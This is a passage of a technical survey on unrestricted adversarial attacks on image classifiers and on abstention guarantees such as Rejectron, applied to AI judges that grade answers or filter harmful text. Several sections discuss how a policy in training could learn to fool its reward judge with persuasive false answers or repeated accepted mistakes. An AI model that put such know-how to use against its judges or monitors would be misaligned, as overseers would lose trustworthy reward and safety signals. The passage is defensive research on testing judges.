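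Qin and Uesato's perfect scores are much weaker evidence than 90 days of attacks would have been. Brown and colleagues had already built a deliberately uninteresting defence that stopped both norm-ball attacks. It adds a little random noise to each image and outputs all-or-nothing probabilities. The noise keeps shifting the border that the boundary attack follows, and the all-or-nothing outputs hide how the model responds to small changes, which SPSA relies on. Neither trick makes the classifier better at telling birds from bicycles, and an attacker who read the code could attack the underlying network directly. The tricks also don't help against the spatial attack, which tests rotations and shifts one by one.

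Qin and Uesato trained their network to resist attacks and published the code. But the boundary attack supplied only 100 images, and a model that makes no errors on them could still have a true error rate of about 3%. The contest itself would have allowed no errors, against attackers who could choose a new method after studying the model.

### Whether the contest ever ran

Brown and Olsson had promised to launch the full contest once the community could conclusively beat the fixed attacks. In April 2020, the organizers posted that they were verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. That was still the project's stated status in Ecosyste.ms' copy from October 2024. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a December 2025 listing, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*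 includes "Has this contest been abandoned ?" and, about a year later, "What's the current status of the project?", but nothing about a launch. The contest almost certainly never ran, so nobody knows whether any classifier of the time could have lasted 90 days.

A contest with a similar name did run. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that it received 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. There were no defenders, and each team altered photographs that the organizers had chosen, trying to make fixed models misclassify them. In the early rounds, the organizers gave lower scores to images that looked very different from the originals. They did this mainly to stop entrants from submitting misclassified pictures found online, which Brown and colleagues would have accepted as valid attacks.

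In the final round, five people decided by majority vote whether each altered picture still showed the same thing, and graded its quality. Of the top five teams, the runner-up had fooled the models least often in both early rounds, but Chen and colleagues credit its second place to the good visual quality of most of its pictures. The winner's method tried limits on how much any pixel could change, from 4 to 64 levels, and looked for the smallest one that let it fool the models. It therefore searched inside norm balls even though the contest was "unrestricted", because the scoring rewarded closeness to an original.

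### What a test of judges could borrow

A judge of answers could also have three outputs (accept, reject or abstain) and be required to give the right verdict on at least 80% of clean answers. This would disqualify a judge that rejects everything. But if fewer than a fifth of the clean answers are proofs, a judge could abstain on every proof and still qualify, so a tester should set the requirement separately for each kind of question. Rando and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem for language models. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and people use these models for so many things that no single test set can measure how useful a model remains after a defense is added.

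In training, developers would also have to decide how much to reward the policy when the judge abstains. If the reward is zero, the policy gains nothing by making the judge abstain, but it also gets no credit for a correct answer that the judge can't follow. A later section covers the theory of when abstention can give guarantees.

Attackers who adapt to the judge are just as important for text, but white-box access is harder to arrange. Many widely used models are closed, and Rando and colleagues note that their developers may update them without notice as new attacks appear. A claim that a judge went unbroken for 90 days means little if the developers changed it on day 30. For a judge that supplies rewards, the number of answers judged is probably a better measure than calendar time of how thoroughly the judge has been tested. A policy in training doesn't have access to the judge's code,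 but it submits answers constantly and learns from each verdict.

Unanimous labels are less reliable for proofs than for images. Three people who all see a bird in a clear photograph are very unlikely to be wrong, but a well-written false proof may convince all three graders as well as the judge. The contest would then record a successful attack as a correct answer. Non-experts are especially weak labelers. Rando and colleagues point out that they struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Experts would do better, but they are expensive. If checking a proof takes an hour and each team submits ten a day, using three graders per proof would take 30 hours of expert time per team per day.

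Even for birds and bicycles, the criteria needed explaining. Users of the project asked what "occluded" meant and which of the supplied images were unambiguous, and they questioned some of the training labels. Brown and colleagues had picked this task because people can reliably label any picture that someone might submit. Essays, advice and long arguments often have no verdict that everyone would accept, and a tester following the contest's rules would discard those cases. During training, the judge still has to score them, so a judge could win the contest and still train a policy to write persuasive half-truths.

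For a judge of written answers, the closest match to bird-or-bicycle is a question with a short, known answer. If the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, an attacker could surround the wrong year, 1991, with any argument, invented source or irrelevant text. A labeler would only need to check which year the response finally gives, which takes seconds and no expertise.

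## Images made by generative models, and whether people agree with the labels

An attacker in the bird-or-bicycle contest could have photographed birds, but a program can produce pictures much faster. A few months before the contest was announced, *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that generates the whole image from scratch. There is no labelled original, so a picture meant to show a 3 may not show one. If it shows an 8 and the classifier labels it 8, the classifier is right and the attack has failed, even if the attacker's program records a success.

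### Searching a generator's input

The method uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Song and colleagues chose a variant in which the generator also takes a class as input and an auxiliary classifier learns to recognize each image's class.

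Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 3 that the target classifier f labels as an 8. The attacker gives the generator g the intended class s = 3 and a random list z⁰, then adjusts the list step by step to reduce this loss, where t = 8 is the wrong label:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log f\big(t \mid g(z,s)\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\,D(z) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c\big(s \mid g(z,s)\big)$$

The first term is small when the target assigns a high probability to the image being an 8. The last is small when the auxiliary classifier c assigns a high probability to it being a 3, so c stands in for a human labeler during the search. The middle term penalizes any number in the list that moves more than ε from its starting value. D(z) is the average distance beyond ε over the whole list, counting zero for numbers that stay within it, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. The middle term resembles a norm ball, but it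 limits the generator's input instead of the image, and its centre is random. Song and colleagues included it because the search might otherwise produce the same picture of a 3 every time.

For the final check, five crowd workers either assigned each image a class or marked it as not legitimate, and the majority vote decided. On real handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Two of the targets were digit classifiers with mathematical guarantees. For the stronger one, a proof covered 94.2% of digits against every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so no attack within that limit could succeed on more than 5.8% of them. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 88.8%. For the other classifier, the proven maximum was 35.0% and their success rate was 86.6%. The proofs still hold because they cover only images within the pixel limit. Song and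 colleagues also attacked three classifiers hardened by training on adversarial examples, succeeding 85.2% of the time on handwritten digits, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on faces sorted by gender.

However, the 88.8% and the 5.8% measure different things. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images for each digit, all of which the classifier had mislabelled before workers saw them. The 88.8% is the share of these images in which workers saw the intended digit, so it describes the generator more than the classifier. It does show that a search can find thousands of genuine errors in a classifier with a strong guarantee. Workers agreed with only 57.3% of the intended 1s, but with more than 80% of every other digit.

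### Why a search collects mislabelled images

A search for the classifier's errors also finds the generator's errors. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 5% of the time, and a classifier mislabels 0.5% of clear digits. Of 1,000 pictures meant to show a 3, 50 show something else, and the classifier correctly gives them another label. It also mislabels about 5 of the 950 real 3s. An attacker who keeps every picture that the classifier doesn't call a 3 has about 55 pictures, and about 50 of them are the generator's mistakes. With a more accurate classifier, the generator's mistakes would make up an even larger share.

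The same can happen to a tester who asks a language model for wrong answers. If the model writes a correct one by accident, the judge accepts it, and the tester records a false acceptance.

### Training the generator to attack

Song and colleagues' method keeps the generator fixed and changes only its input. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, trained the generator to make realistic images that the target classifier mislabels. When they trained for both realism and mislabelling from the start, the two aims came to require nearly opposite adjustments to the generator. They therefore trained for realism first and added the attack afterwards, in only some of the training steps. Without this limit, almost all of the images fooled the classifier, but they looked unrealistic and might no longer have shown the intended class.

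Dunn and colleagues report a speedup of 400 to 2,000 times. The older search takes 100 to 500 steps per image, with four passes per step (forwards and backwards through both the generator and the classifier). The trained generator needs one pass per image. The speedup is therefore a ratio of pass counts, not of measured times, and it leaves out the computation needed to train the generator to attack.

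Crowd workers agreed with the intended label for 80% of the images that fooled a certified digit classifier. The figure was 66% when the generator had no attack training. This fits the arithmetic above, because when a generator produces more genuine errors, accidental ones make up a smaller share of its apparent successes.

The attack can also adapt to a retrained classifier. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the generator against a classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data, and trained the classifier until it classified almost all of them correctly. After 30 rounds, a newly trained generator could still find images that fooled the classifier. The workers did not label the images from these rounds, however, so some of the later successes may have been images that no longer showed the intended digit. Song and colleagues' attack, by contrast,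 soon stopped working against a classifier trained on its images. A policy trained against a judge is more like the adaptive generator, because it can also change its output after each repair.

They did not label the ImageNet pictures either, where a large generator fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time after 40 training steps. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder, a standard image-quality score typically fell from 70 to 12.

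### Rotation, colour and style

Semantic attacks usually keep a real photograph and change something about it that people can name. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) includes a short review that lists rotating or shifting the picture and changing an object's pose in a 3D renderer. SemanticAdv, one of the simplest colour attacks, changes each pixel's hue and saturation but not its brightness. The original photograph supplies a label, which usually still fits after a rotation or a change of colour, but a lemon turned green may look like a lime, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

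Poursaeed and colleagues base their attack on a generator with separate settings for large features, such as the camera's viewpoint, and for fine detail. They object that, in Song and colleagues' method, small changes to the input list can greatly alter the picture, and that requiring two classifiers to disagree makes the images worse.

### Diffusion models

By 2025, most new attacks of this kind used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, often guided by a text description. The attacker can nudge the image at each step towards one that the target classifier will mislabel, without changing the diffusion model.

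*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) averages these nudges over several steps and stops applying them once the image fools the classifier. It starts again if a later step undoes the effect. *ScoreAdv* (2025) blends the nudged image with a reference image at each step.

VENOM fooled the classifier it attacked directly with 99.2% of its images. Against classifiers the attacker could not access, an older method called SD-NAE often did better. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues argue that this advantage is misleading because SD-NAE and another rival produced invalid images in nearly half of cases. If an image meant to show a castle no longer shows one, any good classifier will label it as something else, and the attack is counted as a success. This explanation favors their own method, VENOM, but it is plausible, and they concede that a fair comparison would need people to remove the invalid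 images.

Their results also show how high a success rate can be without any attack. They generated ordinary images from the names of ImageNet classes, and a standard classifier, ResNet-50, gave the requested label to 40% of them. After they dropped ambiguous names such as "drake" and "black widow", the figure rose to 72%. Counting every mismatch as a successful attack would therefore give a success rate of 60% on the full list and 28% on the shorter one.

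Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, correct for this by making each adversarial image alongside an unattacked twin. They count only the pairs whose twin the classifier gets right:

$$\text{relative success rate} = P\big(\text{adversarial image mislabelled} \mid \text{twin labelled correctly}\big)$$

During generation, they also keep the adversarial version within a fixed Euclidean distance of its twin. This brings back a kind of ball, centred on a generated image instead of a labelled photograph. The twin makes the adversarial image more likely to show the right thing, but doesn't prove that it does, because no person has labelled either picture.

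A high relative success rate can also be based on few pairs. In an experiment with generated 3D objects, Hu and colleagues report a relative success rate of 92.2%, but the classifier got only 21.5% of unattacked objects right.

### The SCOOTER study

Many of these attacks come with a claim that people won't notice anything wrong with the images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested that claim with 346 people. They start from a photograph x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. An altered version x′, made by a change that no norm on the pixels limits, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

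$$h(x')=h(x),\qquad f(x')\neq h(x'),\qquad \big|\bar r_{\text{altered}}-\bar r_{\text{real}}\big|\le\Delta$$

Here h is the label that people most often give an image, r̄ is their average rating of how real the altered or original images look, and Δ is the largest gap allowed. The definition requires that people most often give both versions of an image the same label, that the classifier disagrees with them about the altered one, and that on average the altered images look almost as real as the originals. This is narrower than earlier definitions. Song and colleagues required only a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, and Dunn and colleagues accepted unrealistic images if people could recognize the class. The definition also excludes both groups' attacks, because they make images from scratch, with no original.

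Fazlija and colleagues chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single labelled object and no visible editing. They attacked a ResNet-50 hardened against changes of up to 4/255. They recruited raters online, paid them about £9 an hour, and screened them for colour blindness and for the ability to tell edited pictures from unedited ones. Each rater saw 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks in random order, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). For the first attack, the researchers invited 128 people and got usable ratings from 74.

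Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between real and altered images could mean only that the study was too small. An attack passes only if the ratings rule out, at the 5% significance level, an average gap of more than 0.2 points in either direction. They chose 0.2 by simulating groups of 50 raters and seeing how much the average rating of real photographs varied.

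None of the six attacks in the main study passed, and neither did a seventh that they tested later.

| Attack | Method | Photographs that fooled the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
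| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA (seventh) | made to fool other classifiers | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Even the smallest gap is five times the permitted one. The two attacks whose images looked most real also fooled the classifier least often. Some of the crudeness may come from the choice of target, since fooling a hardened classifier probably takes larger changes than fooling the ordinary ones in many of the original papers. Raters who have just practised spotting edits are also more suspicious than most people looking at a photograph.

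For judges, though, the first condition matters far more than the third, and the study did not test it. The raters said whether each picture looked real or modified, but not what it showed. If people call a visibly recoloured lizard a lizard and the classifier doesn't, the classifier has still made a genuine error. The result therefore refutes the claim that people can't see the changes, but it doesn't show how many of the images kept their labels.

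ACA is somewhat worrying because Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. More than half of the rated ACA images also fooled all four ordinary classifiers they tried. That could mean ACA exploits a weakness common to many classifiers, or that the object is no longer recognizable. We can't tell which from the number of classifiers fooled.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

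All of the following figures are "success rates".

| Source | Rate | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 88.8% | workers see the intended digit | images that had already fooled a certified classifier |
| Dunn and colleagues | 80% | workers see the intended digit | images that had already fooled a certified classifier |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | 99.2% | the classifier is fooled | generated images |
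| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | a classifier is fooled | pairs with a correctly labelled twin, averaged over six classifiers |
| Fazlija and colleagues, on Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | a hardened classifier is fooled | photographs it had labelled correctly |

Only the first two include a human check of the label, but they leave out how often the search failed to fool the classifier. The others measure how often a classifier was fooled but don't check the label.

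The test set-up can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. VENOM's success rate fell from 99.2% to 34.4% when Hu and colleagues reran the attack and averaged its relative success rate over six classifiers, five of which the attacker had not used to make the images. AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack, scored 98.8% in Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' direct test and 4.9% in Hu and colleagues' average.

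Results also depend on how specific the labels are. ImageNet has separate classes for great white sharks and tiger sharks, and confusing them is a much smaller error than calling a shark a bus. When Hu and colleagues counted only errors that crossed broader categories, their own method's rate fell from 62.0% to 47.9%.

### What human checking repairs

Human labels fix the most serious problem, which is counting the generator's mistakes as the classifier's. They work well for digits, but Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because crowd workers find other datasets, such as CIFAR-10, more ambiguous. A majority vote of five workers is also a looser standard than the unanimity the bird-or-bicycle contest required, since it accepts an image even if two workers disagree with the label.

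Checking the labels can't make the rates comparable, because it doesn't change how many images the attacker tried, which classifier they targeted or how much access they had. It also covers only the images that people look at. An adaptive generator can keep making new ones, and the share that keep their labels may change as it trains.

Automatic substitutes for human raters have not been reliable. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures of image quality, Natural Color Fool came first, although people had rated its images the least real. They also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rate the images, which cost about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for human raters. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs, but negative ratings to only 29% of AdvPP's altered ones. Newer models may well do better, but they can also be fooled, as can the language models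 that evaluate jailbreaks.

Someone testing a judge of written answers could likewise pair each answer with a twin. A model would write a plain wrong answer, then rewrite it to win the judge's approval. The tester would count only the pairs whose plain version the judge rejected. Someone would still have to check that the rewritten answer is wrong, because the easiest way to win approval may be to correct the mistake.

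## Guarantees for arbitrary inputs when the classifier may abstain

The bird-or-bicycle contest would have tested a classifier by inviting attacks for 90 days. A proof would be better because it would also cover attacks that nobody had thought of. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for an algorithm that learns a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples and may abstain on test inputs. An attacker can choose any test inputs, with no limit on distance. The algorithm still makes few errors on the attacker's inputs and abstains on few ordinary ones. The proof depends on assumptions that a judge of text only partly meets.

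### Why a classifier that always answers will fail

Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who tries ordinary inputs one by one will find a mistake after about 1,000 attempts on average, and can then submit it 10,000 times, for an error rate of 100% on that batch. More training data makes the first mistake harder to find but doesn't stop anyone from repeating it. A policy in training repeats wrong answers that a judge accepts in much the same way.

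Training data may also contain no information about some inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019, none of which show COVID-19.

Abstention alone isn't enough, because if the classifier decides in advance which inputs to answer, an attacker can look for a mistake among those and repeat it. The algorithm therefore receives the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Ten thousand near-copies of one input are then suspicious as a group, even if each looks normal by itself.

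### The error rate and the rejection rate

Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs, which supplies the training examples, and Q the distribution of test inputs, which may be completely different. The learner produces a classifier f and a set S of inputs on which it answers. With c(x) as the correct label, the two rates are

$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S \text{ and } f(x)\neq c(x)]$$

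The first is the share of ordinary inputs on which the classifier abstains. The second is the share of test inputs that it answers wrongly. The learner succeeds if

$$\Pr\big[\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q \le \tau\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

for every P, every Q and every correct rule in a known class, where τ is a chosen limit and δ a small probability of bad luck in drawing the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning. The difficulty is in keeping both rates low at once.

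### Learning an interval

Suppose a temperature is safe if it lies in some unknown interval. If the training examples include safe temperatures of 15, 18 and 24 degrees, and the nearest unsafe ones are 10 and 30, the learner can abstain between 10 and 15 and between 24 and 30. The examples determine the right label everywhere else, so the learner makes no errors, whatever the attacker submits.

The case with no safe training examples is harder, because the safe interval could lie in any one of the gaps between neighbouring examples. The learner can abstain in every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answer "unsafe" everywhere else. It can then be wrong only on inputs in the safe interval, which lies within a single gap, so it makes at most k errors.

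This also shows how the two rates trade off. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, and k is 100. The learner gets at most 1% of the test inputs wrong. No more than 100 gaps can contain over 100 test inputs each, and an average gap contains about 0.01% of ordinary inputs, so the learner abstains on about 1% of ordinary inputs. (An attacker who fills the widest gaps can raise this to between 5% and 6%.) Reducing k to 10 would cut the errors to 0.1% but raise the abstentions to about 10%. Setting k near the square root of the number of examples gives the best balance.

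### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron extends this idea to other classes of rules. It takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and works as follows.

1. Train a classifier f that makes as few errors as possible on the training examples.
2. Look for a rival rule in the class that agrees with f on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
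3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share τ of the test batch, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with f on everything that is left.

Suppose a judge receives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are copies of one false proof that it would accept. If some rival agrees with the judge on all the training answers but rejects the proof, those answers don't settle whether the proof is right, and the judge abstains on all 300 copies. It would also abstain if the proof were correct and such a rival rejected it. With a τ of 1%, a single copy wouldn't be enough to make it abstain.

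The error guarantee follows from the correct rule being in the class. That rule agrees with f on the training examples, because f fits them perfectly. If f were still wrong on more than a share τ of the test batch, the correct rule would be a strong enough rival to keep the algorithm running. So when the algorithm stops, the share of errors is certain to be at most τ.

The rejection rate stays low on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Each round removes more than a share τ of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/τ rounds, and the rule for abstaining uses few rivals. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example. A rule this simple is very unlikely to accept every training example by luck and still reject many fresh ones.

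### The bound

The complexity of a class, d, is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. An interval can include or exclude each of two points as it likes, but it can't include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test batch and the rejection rate on a fresh ordinary batch are each at most

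$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For intervals, with δ at 1%, the bound is 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. Ignoring logarithms, it shrinks like the square root of d/n, whereas the bound for ordinary learning without an attacker shrinks like d/n.

No algorithm can avoid the square root for every class. For example, suppose ordinary inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 80,000, all equally likely. Exactly two are positive, both somewhere between 1 and 400, and the attacker submits only numbers in that range. A learner's 10,000 training examples cover about an eighth of the numbers. If it abstains on the roughly 350 unseen numbers up to 400, it rejects 0.44% of ordinary inputs. If it labels them all negative, it gets about 0.44% of the attacker's inputs wrong, but only 0.002% of ordinary inputs. Extra unlabelled inputs don't help,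 because the learner already has the attacker's range.

The formula above covers a white-box attacker who also sees the training examples and knows the correct rule. The attacker can replace as many inputs in an ordinary test batch as they like, and can calculate where Rejectron will abstain on any batch. But Rejectron chooses S after the attacker commits to a batch. If it kept the same S for the next batch, the attacker could find one of the remaining errors and repeat it.

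### Wrong labels

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit for the case where even the best rule in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, in both training and testing. No algorithm can then guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its abstention rate on ordinary inputs add up to less than √(η/8), however many examples it has. If η is 2%, this minimum is 5%. For the same η, Rejectron is guaranteed only to keep errors to at most 44% of test inputs and abstentions to at most 80% of ordinary ones, even with unlimited data.

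If label errors are purely random, and each label has its own chance of being wrong that is always below one half, the learner can first use extra examples to correct the labels. The number of extra examples grows with d times n squared.

People who grade answers make both kinds of mistakes. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human raters who scored the accuracy of answers had an average kappa of 0.801, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had only two verdicts and used each half the time, they would agree on 90% of answers. When two raters disagree, at least one is wrong, so raters would be wrong at least 5% of the time on average. If a fluent false proof fools most of them, the mistake is systematic and more labels won't remove it. At an η of 5%, the minimum is about 8%, and Rejectron's limit on abstentions exceeds 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing.

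### Why nothing can limit abstentions on the attacker's inputs

The definition limits abstentions only on ordinary inputs, much as the contest's 80% rule did. If the attacker's inputs have nothing in common with the training examples, abstaining on all of them may be the only way to avoid errors. What Goldwasser and colleagues can prove is that

$$\text{rej}_Q \le \text{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{TV}$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If an attacker replaces 30% of an ordinary batch, the classifier's abstention rate rises by at most 30 percentage points.

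This limit can be very loose. Suppose someone trains a classifier on 100 equally common mushroom species and tests it on ten species, nine familiar and one new. The distance is 0.91, but the classifier only has to abstain on the new species, which makes up a tenth of the batch.

This is a serious limitation when training a policy. If the policy learns a valid style of proof that is absent from the judge's training data, the judge may be unable to distinguish it from an attack and may abstain on every such proof.

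### The experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. On ordinary letters, the network's error rate was 1.3% and the forest's was 3.6%. Each test batch had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary letters. For the other half of the adversarial batch, the attacker took the first image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 versions of it, changing one pixel by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. In a second batch, the other half was capital letters.

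The experiments used a simplified form of Rejectron, which trained a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and abstained on those that clearly came from the test batch. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate in both batches and abstained on few ordinary letters in either.

SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides where to abstain without seeing the test batch, had an error rate of only 0.81% on the batch with capitals, and it abstained almost only on capitals. On the adversarial batch, it failed to abstain on the repeated mistakes, and its reported error rate was 76.78%. This can't be the rate for the whole batch as described, because half of it was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never got wrong. It probably describes the adversarial half.

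However, near-copies of eight images are among the easiest attacks to spot. An attacker with a million ordinary letters could have submitted about 13,000 different ones that the neural network misclassifies. The second classifier would then have needed to learn what these letters have in common. The theorem covers the full algorithm against such an attack, but the experiment didn't include one.

### The assumptions applied to judges of text

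A judge that supplies rewards receives answers in batches, and it could choose where to abstain separately for each batch. The white-box guarantee holds for all batches at once, so the judge could reuse the same labelled answers in every round. If the other assumptions held, the wrong answers it accepts would make up at most a share τ of each batch, however long the policy trained. But the test batch has to be about as large as the training set, and a batch in reinforcement learning usually contains only hundreds or thousands of answers. A judge that grades answers one at a time has no batch, although it could review a day's answers together and withdraw some verdicts.

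The theorem also requires the correct rule to belong to a class that the learner knows, and the class has to be simple enough for the bound to be useful. These requirements conflict because a simpler class is less likely to contain the correct rule. The formula gives the following numbers for limits of 10% on errors and 10% on abstentions.

| Class of rules | Complexity d | Labelled examples needed, with as many test inputs |
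|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 5,500 |
| Weighted sums of 1,000 features | 1,001 | 4.6 million |
| A class with d of one billion | 1,000,000,000 | 8.8 trillion |

A judge that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding would fit the second row. But the theorem would then apply only if some weighted sum separated every right answer from every wrong one, which is implausible when an embedding hardly distinguishes a true account of two battles from one that reverses them. A large neural network is more likely to contain a nearly correct rule. Its complexity, though, is typically at least its number of adjustable weights, which puts it in the last row or beyond. These are worst-case figures, and a real judge might need far fewer examples, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that fewer are enough.

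Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, obtain a guarantee for language-model judges without assuming anything about their complexity. They record the judge's verdict and its uncertainty on a set of answers with known labels. They look for the most lenient uncertainty threshold at which they can be, say, 95% confident that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives is below a target. For example, 59 verdicts without an error would support a target of 5%. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if it is still too uncertain.

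The proof requires new answers to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds one confident mistake and repeats it. The assumption can also fail without an attacker, when the judge is used on another model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes part of the unreliability of harmful-text judges to differences in how models write.

### Later work on the cost of computation

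Rejectron has to find the best rival in the class at every step. For many simple classes this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Neural network training usually finds a good rival but doesn't guarantee the best one. If training misses a rival, the judge may answer where it should have abstained.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this search with an easier one. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that the classifier labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, it repeatedly trains rules that pick out test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it abstains on whatever they pick out. They also showed that some simple classes probably remain hard, such as the class of rules that accept an input if it meets every condition on a list. An efficient PQ learner for this class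 would solve a famous problem in learning theory, which Klivans, Patel and colleagues still described as open in May 2026 in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

In a second paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), Kalai and Kanade charged a fixed cost for each abstention instead of limiting the rejection rate on ordinary inputs. The algorithm abstains so as to minimize the worst possible cost on the test batch, over all rules that fit the training examples. With α as the cost of an abstention relative to an error, the average cost is at most

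$$\alpha\times(\text{share of inputs the attacker changed}) + \frac{2d\log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For intervals with 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.64%, compared with 7.6% in the earlier bound. The algorithm avoids the square root because it only has to do well on the current batch. This seems better suited to a judge that supplies rewards, provided that someone can set a numerical penalty for abstaining.

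### Testing for a change in the inputs

A learner can also accept or reject a whole batch. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires the learner to have low error whenever it accepts, and to accept when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. One of the paper's methods compares the averages of features, and of products of features, between the training and test inputs. It is efficient for several classes of classifiers if the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and it assumes nothing about the test inputs. Answers written by language models don't follow any such distribution. The learner is also allowed to reject a whole batch because of a few odd inputs, so an attacker might be able to block every verdict.

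Klivans, Patel and colleagues later showed that rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting single inputs if the training distribution can be anything, because an efficient algorithm for either task can be turned into one for the other. Even a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the three-feature classifier at the start, is therefore probably hard to learn in this setting. They found an efficient algorithm for such classifiers when the learner can choose inputs and get their labels before seeing the test batch. For a judge, this would mean paying experts to grade answers that the judge selects.

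Other work studies inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), some of these inputs come from an attacker. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a method that adjusts how often a language model abstains, using feedback on its answers. The method kept the error rate under control when the questions switched from one collection to another. When random noise replaced the model's confidence score half of the time, the method still moved the error rate towards its target, but the model abstained more often.

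## Classifiers of harmful text tested with unrestricted inputs

A classifier of harmful text judges whether a passage contains something that a system should not show, rather than whether an answer is correct. An attacker can write anything, and often only people can determine the right verdict. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a simple case, injuries in fiction, and paid people to find passages that their classifier wrongly let through. The attackers could write whatever they liked within a four-sentence format and a maximum length.

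### The injury filter

A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote a fourth. The classifier scored from 0 to 1 how likely this continuation was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the filter discarded the continuation and the language model wrote another.

Human labelers supplied the reference labels. A continuation counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Labelers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as "yes" in the classifier's training. For the final tests, two people labeled each text and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary texts and 10.2% of adversarial ones,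 so the reference labels were less certain for adversarial texts.

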